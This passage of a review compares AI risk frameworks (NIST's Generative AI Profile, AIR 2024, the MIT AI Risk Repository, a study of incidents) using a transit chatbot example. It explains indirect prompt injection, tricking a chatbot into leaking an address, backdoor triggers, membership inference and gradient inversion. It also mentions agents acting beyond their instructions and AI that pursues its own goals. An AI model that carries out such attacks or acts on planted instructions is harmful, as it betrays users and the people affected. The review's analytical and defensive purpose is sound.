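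| Information integrity | People can more easily make and spread content that blurs fact with opinion or fiction, including in large disinformation campaigns. | Something to protect |
| Information security | The system makes cyberattacks easier to carry out and also gives attackers a new target. | Something to protect |
| Intellectual property | The system makes it easier to copy protected works without authorisation or to expose trade secrets. | Something to protect |
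| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | People can more easily make or obtain abusive imagery, including sexual images of children and intimate images of adults who did not consent. | Content |
| Value chain and component integration | Organisations build in data, models or software from suppliers without tracing or vetting them properly. | The supply chain |

NIST acknowledges that it named some risks after their outcome, some after their object and some after their source. In a footnote, it also groups them into malfunctions of the model, misuse by people, and effects on society, a scheme partly taken from an international report on AI safety published in Britain. Data privacy appears in all three groups. That makes sense, since a chatbot might give out a bus driver's home address by accident or because a stalker tricked it. Human-AI configuration appears only under misuse, which fits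 less well because a passenger who trusts the chatbot too much isn't misusing it.

The profile also links each risk to the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. These links should help an organisation decide which characteristics to examine, but many are too broad to narrow the choice. The profile links ten of the twelve risks to "safe", and the value chain risk to all seven.

Some of the risk descriptions are out of date. Under CBRN, NIST cites research that found language models were little more helpful than a search engine for planning a biological attack. NIST limited this finding to the models of the time and recommended continued monitoring, so it does not cover models released since.

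### Confabulation, from definition to action

If the transit agency's chatbot tells a passenger that the number 12 bus runs on Christmas Day when it doesn't, that is confabulation, NIST's preferred word for hallucination. NIST reports that some commenters thought "hallucination" makes a machine sound human. Confabulation also covers answers that stray from the user's question or contradict something the chatbot said earlier in the conversation.

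Like Weidinger and colleagues, NIST attributes false answers to the way models predict likely words. The risk arises when a passenger believes a false answer and goes to the stop. An invented source, such as a holiday timetable that does not exist, makes the error more convincing. NIST's own example is more serious, because a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

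NIST labels 18 actions as relevant to confabulation: three under Govern, ten under Measure, five under Manage and none under Map. The agency could use them in roughly this order.

1. When choosing a model to adapt, it looks at how the candidates score on benchmarks (MS-2.3-001). It avoids drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests (MS-2.5-001).
2. It sets a minimum standard that the chatbot must meet before launch (GV-1.3-002). NIST gives no figure. The agency might decide that at most 1% of timetable answers may be wrong.
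3. It tests the chatbot in realistic conditions (MS-4.2-002) and checks the sources that the chatbot cites (MS-2.5-003). If 12 of 500 answers are wrong, the error rate is 2.4% and the launch has to wait.
4. It examines whether the test measures what it should (MS-2.13-001). If all 500 questions concerned weekdays, the result says little about Christmas.
5. It explains to passengers what they are about to use before they start (GV-5.1-002).
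6. After launch it monitors the answers (MG-4.1-002) and keeps a record of errors and near misses (MG-4.3-002). If the model falls outside the agency's limits, the agency retrains or withdraws it (MG-3.2-009).

A search by risk label can miss relevant actions. NIST lists two of the most obvious precautions against confabulation under Map: comparing the system's output with known facts (MP-2.3-001) and fact-checking it (MP-2.3-003). It labels both only with information integrity, so an agency that searched the tables for "confabulation" would miss them. The agency would do better to read every action in the subcategories that apply to it.

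### Criticisms and possible replies

The mixed headings make it hard to count incidents. If the chatbot falsely says that a named driver was drunk at work, the agency could record it as confabulation, a privacy problem or a failure of information integrity. Two agencies with identical incidents could therefore report different totals. NIST designed the list for managing risk, and organisations can regroup the categories as they like. In a checklist, overlap mostly means that someone considers the same problem twice, but it makes the twelve headings unreliable for statistics.

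The profile's lack of thresholds is a bigger problem. An agency that tolerated wrong answers in 20% of cases would have followed GV-1.3-002 as fully as one that tolerated 1%. Following the profile is therefore weak evidence that a system is trustworthy, unless the organisation also publishes its limits and results.

The lack of numerical limits is partly justified in a voluntary document meant for every sector. No single error rate would suit both a hospital and a games studio. NIST also describes the science of measuring AI risk as generally immature, so a number chosen in 2024 might have had little evidence behind it. Still, NIST could have included non-binding worked examples of how an organisation might choose a limit.

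The profile also has very little about agents, which act with limited supervision. The phrase "autonomous agents" appears only once among the suggested actions, in a list of security threats under MS-2.7-001. If the transit agency let an agent reschedule buses, the profile would offer little guidance on how much authority to give the agent or when a person should approve its decisions.

NIST could reply that its stated scope covered risks for which there was evidence in mid-2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Some of the profile's general content also applies to agents. It describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system will later retrieve, and it suggests setting criteria for deactivating a system.

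That reply was reasonable in 2024 but has weakened as agents have spread. NIST now covers part of the subject in a separate draft report on attacks against agentic systems and ways to limit the damage, released on 9 November 2026 and open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft should help a transit agency if someone hijacks its scheduling agent, but the agency would need other guidance for an agent that misunderstands its instructions and cancels half the night buses.

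### The revision of the framework

NIST had not published a revised framework more than a year after the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, its website still described a revised version as in progress. Its AI programme page, updated on 30 September 2026, mentions no new edition.

The dispute is partly about who decides what the framework covers. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, and calls it a consensus resource. The instruction to delete three subjects comes from outside that process. But NIST is a federal agency, and an elected administration can reasonably claim a say in what its agencies recommend. The framework is also voluntary, so organisations can keep examining these subjects whatever the new edition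 contains.

The effect of the revision depends largely on whether NIST removes only words or also the checks behind them. If a chatbot gives useless answers in Czech, an agency can measure that fault under the heading "equity" or "performance across languages". If the revision dropped the check, an agency that relied on the framework might never look for the fault.

The White House's instruction applies to the framework, which is a separate document from the profile, but the profile reprints the framework's subcategories as table headings. One of these, Map 1.2, calls for teams that reflect demographic diversity, so a change to the framework could make the two documents inconsistent. Three of the twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) are also close to subjects on the White House's list. Confabulation seems less likely to be affected, since an organisation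 can check whether answers are accurate without using the word "misinformation".

The profile's text appears not to have changed since July 2024. NIST had planned to add risks, subcategories and actions in later revisions, but its newer work has come out in separate documents. One is a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which NIST planned to discuss at a workshop in January 2026. Another, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), concerns a gap that the profile had identified, the lack of formal channels for reporting AI incidents. It announces a report on a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The future work it lists includes better sharing of information about incidents and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users.

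The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. But the order makes NIST's guidance harder to find, because older documents have "AI" in their titles and newer ones have "SI".

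### A profile for critical infrastructure

NIST has also begun work on a profile for critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) names energy, water and transportation among the sectors. The planned profile will apply to more sectors than the US Treasury's adaptation of the framework, which deals only with finance, but to fewer than the Generative AI Profile. It will also cover AI that isn't generative, including systems that control physical equipment.

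*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), which NIST released on 7 April 2026, proposes a guide to the risk management practices that operators should consider before they adopt AI. Stanley also co-wrote the 2024 profile. Operators would use the guide, which is only an outline so far, to tell developers and suppliers what they require. For example, before a supplier starts to build a system, a metro operator could specify how it must behave when a sensor fails.

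Infrastructure operators have stricter needs than most users of a chatbot. Sheh and Stanley list four in particular:

- deterministic behaviour, so that the same input always produces the same result
- explainability
- graceful degradation, which means that a system under strain loses performance gradually and does not collapse
- fail-safe operation, so that a fault leaves the equipment in a safe state

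Deterministic behaviour is difficult for generative models, which can answer the same question in different ways. One example in the concept note suggests a solution. It describes autonomous robots and vehicles with several kinds of sensors, redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers. In a driverless train, an AI system might choose the speed while a simple controller applied the brakes whenever the train exceeded the limit. The operator could test the controller thoroughly, even if nobody could predict every choice the AI system would make.

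Other examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested limits, and diagnostic assistants with an "AI bill of materials", a list of the system's components. The plan also takes account of old equipment, widely spread sites and limited budgets, which are all familiar to transit agencies. Sheh and Stanley want the finished profile to offer practical, measurable steps, including for organisations with little experience of AI. The concept note contains no such steps yet and sets no thresholds.

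NIST invites anyone interested, including industry, user groups, regulators, policymakers and academics, to help shape the profile by joining a "community of interest", with a mailing list and a planned Slack channel for informal discussion. Members can take part in seminars and working sessions, comment on drafts and submit position papers. NIST wants to hear about current uses of AI in infrastructure, existing rules that are hard to apply to it, and places where guidance is missing or contradictory. A transit agency could, for example, describe safety rules written for signalling equipment that never changes its behaviour after installation.

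The concept note gives no date for a first draft. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on 30 September 2026, still links to the concept note, and the programme page, updated the same day, mentions no draft. The new profile is supposed to use the framework's definitions of the trustworthiness characteristics, but NIST is also revising the framework, so those definitions could change before the profile is finished.

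## AIR 2024 and the MIT AI Risk Repository: merging many lists into one

An organisation that wants to use both NIST's profile and the DeepMind taxonomies has to work out where their categories overlap. Two projects that first appeared in 2024 try to save people this work. AIR 2024 merges the rules of governments and AI companies, and the MIT AI Risk Repository merges published risk frameworks.

### How AIR 2024 arrived at 314 categories

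*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) draws on 24 documents. Eight were government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. The other 16 came from nine AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and set out what customers may not do with the companies' models.

The team read every line of the documents, extracted each risk they named, and merged risks that differed only in wording. They did this by hand because they worried that a language model would introduce errors. They then grouped the resulting 314 specific risks from the bottom up into four broad categories.

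| Top-level category | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 | Cybersecurity, and misuse in regulated or automated settings |
| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 | Violence, hate, sexual content, harm to children, self-harm |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 | Political use, economic harm, deception, manipulation, defamation |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 4 | 8 | 145 | Fundamental rights, discrimination, privacy, crime |
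| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 | |

Suppose a passenger asks the transit agency's chatbot how many travel-sickness tablets a child can take. In AIR 2024, the path from the broadest category to the most specific is:

1. system and operational risks
2. operational misuses
3. advice in heavily regulated industries
4. medical advice

The last category merges rules that differ slightly. OpenAI prohibited tailored medical advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession, as well as misleading claims of expertise. If a pharmacist had checked the chatbot's answer, the agency would have had a good defence under OpenAI's rule, but Google's policy contains nothing about review. The merged category shows that both companies have rules covering medical advice, but anyone who needs to comply still has to read the policies.

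The total of 314 also depends on how categories are counted. Zeng and colleagues combined each of 20 protected characteristics, such as age and disability, with each type of discriminatory activity to produce 60 categories. They also combined types of privacy violation with types of data to produce another 72. So 132 of the 314 categories, or 42%, are combinations. These are useful for someone writing test questions, who might otherwise forget to ask about location data. But because the counts depend on these combinations, the table doesn't show that legal risks are almost four times as numerous as system risks.

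### Where companies and governments differ

All the company policies cover harassment, privacy violations, sensitive data and criminal activity, but they agree less on the details. AIR 2024 lists eleven forms of harassment, including doxxing (publishing someone's private details, such as a home address), and no company names more than six of them.

Some risks appear in only one company's policies. Stability AI, known for its image generators, was the only company to specify non-consensual nudity, and only OpenAI's 2024 policy covered attempts to discourage people from voting. None of the companies mentioned worker disempowerment. That category's only source is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force. The order warned against AI that worsens job quality or subjects workers to undue surveillance.

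For transport, healthcare and finance, the most important difference between government and company policies is in how they cover operational misuse. The EU, the US and China all address automated decisions, unsafe autonomous operation and advice in regulated industries. Zeng and colleagues sorted the company documents into 13 sets, only six of which explicitly discussed unsafe autonomous operation. DeepSeek and Baidu each covered more than 90% of the risk categories in China's rules for generative AI services, but had gaps in autonomous operation and regulated advice. Both companies' terms also made users bear the risks of using the service. A hospital or rail operator that relied on such a policy to identify its risks would miss some of the most important ones.

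Taken together, the company policies cover more categories than the government policies. EU law mentions 23 of the 45 level-3 categories, but the AI Act has mandatory requirements for only seven. Zeng and colleagues suggest that governments may therefore have room to add requirements without burdening some companies. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a company can prohibit a use in one sentence of its policy, while a law might require the company to prevent that use.

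Covering more risk categories isn't always better. Zeng and colleagues point out that some categories in Chinese rules, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship. DeepSeek had the broadest coverage of any company partly because its policies include these categories.

### How the MIT team collected 1,725 risks

The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, from August 2024, contained about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks. The version in *The AI risk repository*, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026, has 1,725 categories from 74 frameworks. These frameworks come from researchers, companies and public bodies, and include NIST's Generative AI Profile and AIR 2024.

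The team searched an academic database and seven preprint servers in April 2024, followed citations, and asked experts for suggestions. This produced 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and showed the most promising records first. They stopped after a long run of irrelevant records, leaving 9,343 unscreened. Of the 91 documents they read in full, 43 qualified. Later recommendations added another 31.

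Only 21 of the 74 frameworks came from the original database search. The rest came from citations or from people who suggested them, which probably favours documents already well known among AI safety researchers. The team excluded frameworks that were not in English or were limited to a single industry. The repository therefore leaves out most work specific to transport, healthcare and finance, and the team advises people with a narrow interest to use specialised taxonomies.

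The team sorted the risks using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They took an existing taxonomy, tried to fit the risks into it, changed it where risks didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories worked. This produced two taxonomies. The domain taxonomy classifies risks by the type of hazard or harm and started from DeepMind's 2022 list. The causal taxonomy classifies them by how they arise and started from a 2016 paper by Roman Yampolskiy on how AI systems might become dangerous.

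### Coding one leak in both taxonomies

The causal taxonomy asks three questions about each risk:

- **Entity:** did a human or an AI system cause it?
- **Intent:** was it an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** did it happen before or after deployment?

Each question also has the answer "other", for risks that are unclear or fit both options. The coders followed the original authors' wording and tried not to guess what they meant. This makes the coding more consistent, but similar risks can receive different codes. The table shows how three descriptions of the same leaked address would probably be coded.

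| Description | Entity | Intent | Timing | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers leave drivers' addresses in the training data | Human | Unintentional | Before deployment | Privacy and security |
| The chatbot reveals a driver's address | AI | Unintentional | After deployment | Privacy and security |
| A stalker tricks the chatbot into revealing a driver's address | Human | Intentional | After deployment | Privacy and security |

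The domain stays the same because the harm does. The causal codes differ, which can help an organisation choose a remedy.

In the 2026 version, AI systems cause 42% of the coded risks and humans cause 38%. Intentional and unintentional risks account for 35% each. Most risks (62%) arise after deployment, and 13% arise before it. The most common combination, at 18%, is a human intentionally causing harm with a deployed system.

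MIT Sloan, the university's business school, reported rather different figures for the first version, attributing 51% of risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. The newer frameworks may describe more risks as things people do, so the difference doesn't show that humans have become more dangerous since 2024.

The coding has other weaknesses. One person coded each risk, consulting the team when necessary, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories. About one risk in seven was too vague to code or didn't meet the team's definition of a risk.

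### What the frameworks mention

The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the frameworks that listed risks the team could code.

| Domain | Share of all risks | Frameworks that mention it | Most frequently mentioned subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 70% | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (63%) |
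| Privacy and security | 13% | 67% | Compromise of privacy (56%) |
| Misinformation | 5% | 47% | False or misleading information (37%) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 73% | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%) |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 52% | Loss of human agency and autonomy (34%) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 77% | Inequality and decline in employment quality (44%) |
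| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 78% | Lack of capability or robustness (56%) |

Only two frameworks mention the welfare and rights of AI systems, and five mention risks from several AI systems interacting. Discrimination of some kind appears in 63% of frameworks, but unequal performance across groups, such as a chatbot that works badly in Czech, appears in only 16%.

The median framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest, Gipiškis et al. (2024), covers 20. In the repository's first version, which had 23 subdomains, frameworks covered 34% on average and the broadest covered 70%, according to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL). The broadest framework now covers a larger share, but the typical one still covers about a third.

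A taxonomy with more categories doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of risk. AIR 2024 has 314 categories but covers 11 of the MIT repository's subdomains, while NIST's profile covers 10 with only twelve risks. DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy covers 15. The MIT team placed none of AIR 2024's categories under misinformation, which mainly concerns unintended falsehoods, or under AI system safety. This is largely because Zeng and colleagues collected rules about how people may use models and left out documents on general problems such as hallucination. An organisation that used only AIR 2024 could therefore overlook the risk that its chatbot gives passengers the wrong departure times.

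The coverage figures can also be too low. The coders put each risk in a single subdomain, even if it fitted several. NIST's "information security" risk includes both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them, but the repository lists NIST under cyberattacks and not under AI system vulnerabilities, probably because the coders could pick only one.

### Why frequent mentions don't mean greater danger

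The repository shows how many authors wrote about a risk and how finely they divided it, but it doesn't record how likely or severe the risk is. For example, slippery platforms may injure more rail passengers than terrorism does, even if 60 safety manuals mention terrorism and only 20 mention slippery platforms.

A single framework that lists many detailed risks in one category can considerably raise that category's share of all the coded risks. For example, multi-agent risks make up 3% of the total, the same share as false or misleading information, even though they appear in only 7% of the frameworks, compared with 37% for false information. One of the five frameworks that mention multi-agent risks deals with nothing else.

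The number of categories per source varies a lot. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), nine frameworks added about 600 categories in April 2025, and another nine added about 200 that December. The Initiative, which maintains the repository, had added AIR 2024 a year earlier, in an update of 13 frameworks and about 300 categories, so it can't have entered all 314 of AIR 2024's categories separately. If it had, privacy and discrimination would look like much bigger subjects, even though the risks themselves would be the same.

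Counting how many frameworks mention a risk avoids this problem but creates another, because authors borrow from each other. The three DeepMind taxonomies cover much the same risks and share several authors, so a risk that appears in all three is counted three times even though it comes from essentially one body of research.

The repository works better as a checklist. A transit agency could check whether each of the 24 subdomains applies to its chatbot, and might find a risk no one had thought of. It would then need other evidence to decide which risks to address first. In its guidance for AI assistants that use its data, the MIT AI Risk Initiative recommends its expert survey for questions about which risks matter most, and warns against confusing predicted risks with reported incidents.

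### What went wrong in 499 real incidents

Reported incidents show which risks have already caused harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) uses incidents from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. People submit incidents to these databases, and reviewers check them. Li and colleagues kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault.

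For each incident, two researchers recorded the type of output, who suffered harm, what the harm was and what had gone wrong. They coded a tenth of the incidents during a joint training phase and the rest independently, then discussed every disagreement. When a report didn't say whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed someone had, so some of the harms in the dataset may never have happened. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and the researchers assumed that this was the wrong decision.

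Li and colleagues listed 41 harms in 12 categories. They also listed 14 failure modes, or ways for things to go wrong, which they group by stage. An incident can have several failure modes, so the counts add up to more than the 499 incidents.

| Stage | Incidents | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56) |
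| Release | 9 | Uses the developer did not anticipate (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

Malicious use played a part in 40% of the incidents and hallucination in 11%. Many of the malicious cases involved deepfakes, such as imitations of company executives for fraud, fake scenes with politicians, and non-consensual pornographic images. Another 80 incidents involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, where people expected human work but received AI output. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submissions.

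Most incidents harmed someone other than the user. Li and colleagues argue that this weakens accountability, since the people who benefit from the technology often don't bear its risks. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harmed the user and few were malicious. Li and colleagues think generative AI explains the difference, which is plausible because older systems couldn't imitate a voice or a face so easily. But the earlier study used language models to classify the incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method.

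Some harms occurred only because two things went wrong. When lawyers submitted invented cases to a court, the model had hallucinated and the lawyers had not checked its answer. A more accurate model or a more careful lawyer would have prevented the harm. A transit agency therefore has reason both to improve its chatbot and to tell passengers where to check its answers.

### How the incidents compare with the frameworks

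The repository and the incident study use different categories, so they can only be compared roughly. Malicious use accounts for 40% of the incidents, but the repository's domain for malicious actors contains only 16% of the risks. The repository's largest domain is AI system safety, with 26% of the risks. AI systems that pursue their own goals are mentioned in 49% of the frameworks, but none of the 14 failure modes describes them. Environmental harm appears in 38% of the frameworks, while models' resource consumption was a cause in only three incidents.

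These differences don't prove that the frameworks have the wrong priorities. A framework is supposed to include harms that haven't happened yet, and the study, published in May 2025, predates more recent experience with AI agents. Both databases also define an incident as a single event, so they can miss harms that build up gradually, such as those from electricity use, artists losing work, or students losing the habit of thinking for themselves.

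The incidents are also a biased sample. Journalists and the public notice a celebrity deepfake more readily than a wrong answer about a bus. Companies have little reason to report problems they find during development, and people who secretly use AI at work or university try to keep that use from being recorded.

This bias could easily reverse the order of the failure modes by frequency. Suppose, hypothetically, that the databases contained one in ten cases of malicious use but only one in a thousand harmful hallucinations. The 198 and 56 reported incidents would then represent 1,980 malicious uses and 56,000 hallucinations. The study is good evidence that certain harms occur and of how they happen, but weak evidence of how common they are.

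Even so, it points to a gap in many benchmarks. TrustLLM and TrustGen mostly test whether a model behaves well towards the person using it. Li and colleagues conclude that testing a model's capabilities mainly protects users, and that protecting everyone else requires studying how people use the model. For example, a fraudster could use an accurate and robust voice generator to imitate the head of a transit agency.

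The MIT repository added this study in December 2025 as one of its 74 frameworks, and the study covers 15 of the repository's subdomains. The database therefore gives a failure that occurred 198 times the same status as a hypothetical one.

### Which industries the rules cover

The MIT group has also used its taxonomies to sort laws, standards and other governance documents from AGORA, an archive kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues piloted the method on more than 950 documents in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025). According to CSET, they first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The team then extended the method to more than 1,000 documents for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, using the archive as it stood on 23 March 2026.

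The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Sectors Covered* reports how well each document covers every industry in the standard North American classification, as judged by a language model. The documents most often cover public administration, scientific research, the information industry and national security. They seldom cover accommodation and food, property rental, or management and support services. The team concludes that the documents give less coverage to industries that deal directly with consumers or employ many people.

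The team doesn't name transport, healthcare or finance among the sectors with the most or least coverage. A low count wouldn't show that an industry lacked rules, because AGORA only collects documents that directly address AI. A railway's general safety rules apply to an AI system that controls its trains, but they wouldn't be in AGORA if they didn't mention AI. Hospitals and banks also have many older obligations that still apply when they buy a new kind of software.

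An earlier dashboard in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's map shows that the documents most often cover security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. Concentration of power is among the least covered risks, although 41% of the frameworks in the repository mention it. Framework writers seem more willing than lawmakers to raise this risk, perhaps because it is hard to turn into a requirement that a particular company can meet.

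The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that these results are only indicative. Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal. The language model also tends to report coverage where a document discusses governance only in general terms. The team chose its method using only six documents, and in 2026 it was still working on a systematic validation.

### A Korean dataset built from both lists

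Lim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *AssurAI*, used both lists to build a Korean-language safety dataset of 11,480 text, image, video and audio items. Most existing datasets are in English and contain only text.

A group of specialists in AI, education and psychology chose 35 risk factors, 30 from AIR 2024 and five from the MIT repository. They looked for risks that were internationally recognised, relevant to Korean society and easy to turn into test items. Researchers wrote the first 10% of the items as examples for paid crowdworkers, who wrote the rest. Three people independently labelled each item, and experts checked for errors and bias. The items use eight types of prompt, including conversations that move gradually towards a dangerous subject and prompts that ask the model to play a role.

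The 30 factors from AIR 2024 all correspond to level-3 categories, which makes it easy to see what Lim and colleagues left out:

| AIR 2024 top-level category | Level-3 categories | Used in AssurAI |
|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 6 | 0 |
| Content safety risks | 17 | 17 |
| Societal risks | 14 | 8 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 8 | 5 |

The list covers all of the content risks but has no factor for operational ones, such as medical advice, automated decisions and unsafe autonomous operation. Lim and colleagues didn't intend it to be comprehensive, and a test item about hate speech is easier to write than one about an AI system that runs equipment without supervision. But a hospital or transit operator in Korea would need other tests for the risks most specific to its work.

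Lim and colleagues also omit AIR 2024's category for disempowered workers. Two of the five factors they take from the MIT repository partly make up for this. One covers inequality and declining job quality, and the other covers the devaluation of human effort. The remaining three are overreliance, loss of autonomy and "competitive dynamics".

Lim and colleagues changed the meaning of the last of these, competitive dynamics. In the MIT repository, it means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Lim and colleagues define it as a few companies monopolising AI and distorting competition, which is closer to a different MIT subdomain, on the centralisation of power. Slattery and colleagues built the repository partly to stop people from using one name for different risks. Anyone comparing results through these shared labels should therefore check the definitions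 first.

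## Transport planning: how a four-part general survey became a six-part sector list

Transport planners use generative AI to forecast demand, fill gaps in traffic data, simulate new road layouts and summarise residents' comments on a plan. *Generative AI in Transportation Planning* (Da, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what could make such tools untrustworthy. It takes four dimensions from a general survey of generative models and adds two.

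### The general survey and its threats

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Trustworthiness Landscape of State-of-the-art Generative Models*, sort threats from language models and diffusion models under privacy, security, fairness and responsibility. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Fan and colleagues argue that what counts as trustworthy varies between regions and over time, so relying heavily on metrics can mislead. They posted the survey in July 2023 and revised it several times before the *International Journal of Computer Vision* accepted it in February 2025.

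A model meets their privacy standard only if nobody can feasibly derive information about its training data at any point in the model's life. One attack that violates this standard is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a record x tries to find out whether it was in the training set. Models usually fit their training data better than new data, so a simple attack measures the model's error on the record, ℓ(x), and concludes that the record was in the training set if ℓ(x) is below some threshold. If a transit agency trained a model only on journeys by dialysis patients, confirming that a passenger's journey was in the training set would reveal their illness.

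In data extraction, the attacker starts without a record and prompts the model until it reproduces something it has memorised. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with Getty Images' 2023 lawsuit against Stability AI, whose image generator had produced pictures containing Getty's watermark. Getty sells its pictures publicly, so the case is better evidence of memorisation than of a loss of privacy.

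Attackers can also recover data during training. In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each computes a gradient, which shows how to adjust the model to fit its own data better, and sends only that to a central server. An attacker who sees the gradient g can start with random dummy data x′ and adjust them until their gradient matches g, by minimising ‖∇ℓ(x′) − g‖². The dummy data may then closely resemble the originals. Adding noise to the gradients makes this harder, as does encryption, though encryption requires a lot of computation.

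Under security, Fan and colleagues distinguish adversarial attacks from backdoors. In an adversarial attack, the attacker makes a small change δ to an input x, chosen to maximise the model's error ℓ(x + δ, y), where y is the right answer, while keeping the change below a size ε that people would notice. Installing a backdoor requires access to the model or its data during training. For example, an attacker might add training pictures in which a small yellow sticker always comes with the wrong label. The model then works normally except on pictures with the sticker, so ordinary tests would probably miss the problem.

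The fairness part is about biased output and covers stereotypes, social norms and preferences. For example, an image generator might draw nearly every bus driver as a man because nearly all the bus drivers in its training pictures were men.

Responsibility has three levels, each harder to achieve than the last. People should be able to tell AI-generated content from human work (identifiability), trace it to the model that made it (traceability) and authenticate it (verifiability). Watermarks help with tracing. In one common method for text, software uses a secret key to select about half the vocabulary at each step and makes those words more likely to appear. A detector with the key then counts the selected words. A 200-word human text would contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7. A count of 130 would be strong evidence that AI wrote the text, although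 someone could remove the watermark by rewriting it.

### The six dimensions in transport

Da and colleagues cite the survey when they introduce their dimensions and follow it closely. For example, they list the same three consequences of a privacy leak (lost trust, malicious use and breaches of regulation) in the same order. The table shows how they apply each dimension to transport.

| Dimension | Origin | Transport example | Suggested remedy |
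|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Survey | Location histories reveal home addresses and regular routes | Models that protect user data |
| Security | Survey | An altered traffic sign misleads a driverless car, or a backdoor lets someone manipulate traffic signals | None named |
| Fairness | Survey | Biased predictions lead to worse routes for underserved communities | Alignment with ethical standards |
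| Responsibility | Survey | Planners can recognise an AI-written policy or forecast and trace its origin | Watermarks and metadata |
| Explainability | Added | Planners can find out why a model recommends a new transit line or different signal timings | SHAP and chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Reliability | Added | Forecasts come with a measure of uncertainty, so agencies don't spend money on a guess | Repeated prompting, and retrieval with confidence scores |

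SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. Suppose a model forecasts 100 passengers for a bus on an ordinary day, 120 in rain, 70 in the school holidays and 80 on a rainy day in the holidays. Rain adds 20 passengers if we consider it first and 10 if we consider it after the holidays, so SHAP assigns it the average, 15. The holidays likewise get −35, and 100 + 15 − 35 = 80. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. A planner can then see how much each input changed the forecast, but not whether the change was justified.

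In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out its steps before answering. Da and colleagues advise using it to make recommendations easier to follow, but they warn in the same paper that language models can give plausible but misleading explanations. Even when a model's argument for a new tram line is easy to follow, a planner still has to check the figures.

Repeated prompting has a similar weakness. It means asking the same question several times in slightly different words and treating agreement as a sign of confidence. This catches a model that is guessing, but not one that consistently makes the same mistake, such as a chatbot that has learned an old holiday timetable and gives it every time.

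### What changed besides the examples

Fairness changed most. In the general survey it concerns biased content, while Da and colleagues are mainly concerned with how routes, prices and priority in traffic are distributed. A tester can find a stereotype by reading the model's answers one at a time, but finding out whether a district gets worse service requires comparing travel times across the city, because each individual route may look reasonable.

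Transport also warrants its own interpretation of privacy because it involves location data. Removing names from travel records does little to protect privacy if the records still show where each person sleeps and works. Transport systems face the same kinds of security attacks as other generative AI systems, but in transport these attacks can also cause crashes.

Da and colleagues changed the meaning of responsibility without comment. In the general survey, verifying content means authenticating it. They use "verifiability" to mean checking that a plan or forecast matches real transport objectives and expert judgement. Both checks are useful, but an authenticated forecast can still be wrong. An agency that adopted the list could mark this item complete after doing either check.

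The two added dimensions, explainability and reliability, would suit almost any industry. The text on explainability would apply equally well to a hospital if "signal timings" were changed to "drug doses". Reliability is a worthwhile addition because planners commit money for decades based on forecasts, but the techniques listed for it are general.

The adaptation also lost some detail. Da and colleagues recommend federated learning so that agencies can train models together without sharing sensitive data directly. They don't mention in that recommendation that gradients can expose the data, which Fan and colleagues cover at length. They do suggest techniques such as differential privacy elsewhere, which a careful reader could connect to federated learning.

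### Physical safety, liability and other road users

Among the six dimensions, physical harm appears only under security, where an attacker causes it. But a model can also cause a crash by misreading a clean, unaltered sign. That failure would have to go under reliability, where the stated consequences are wasted resources and ineffective policies. Robustness to fog, snow or worn road markings also has no clear place.

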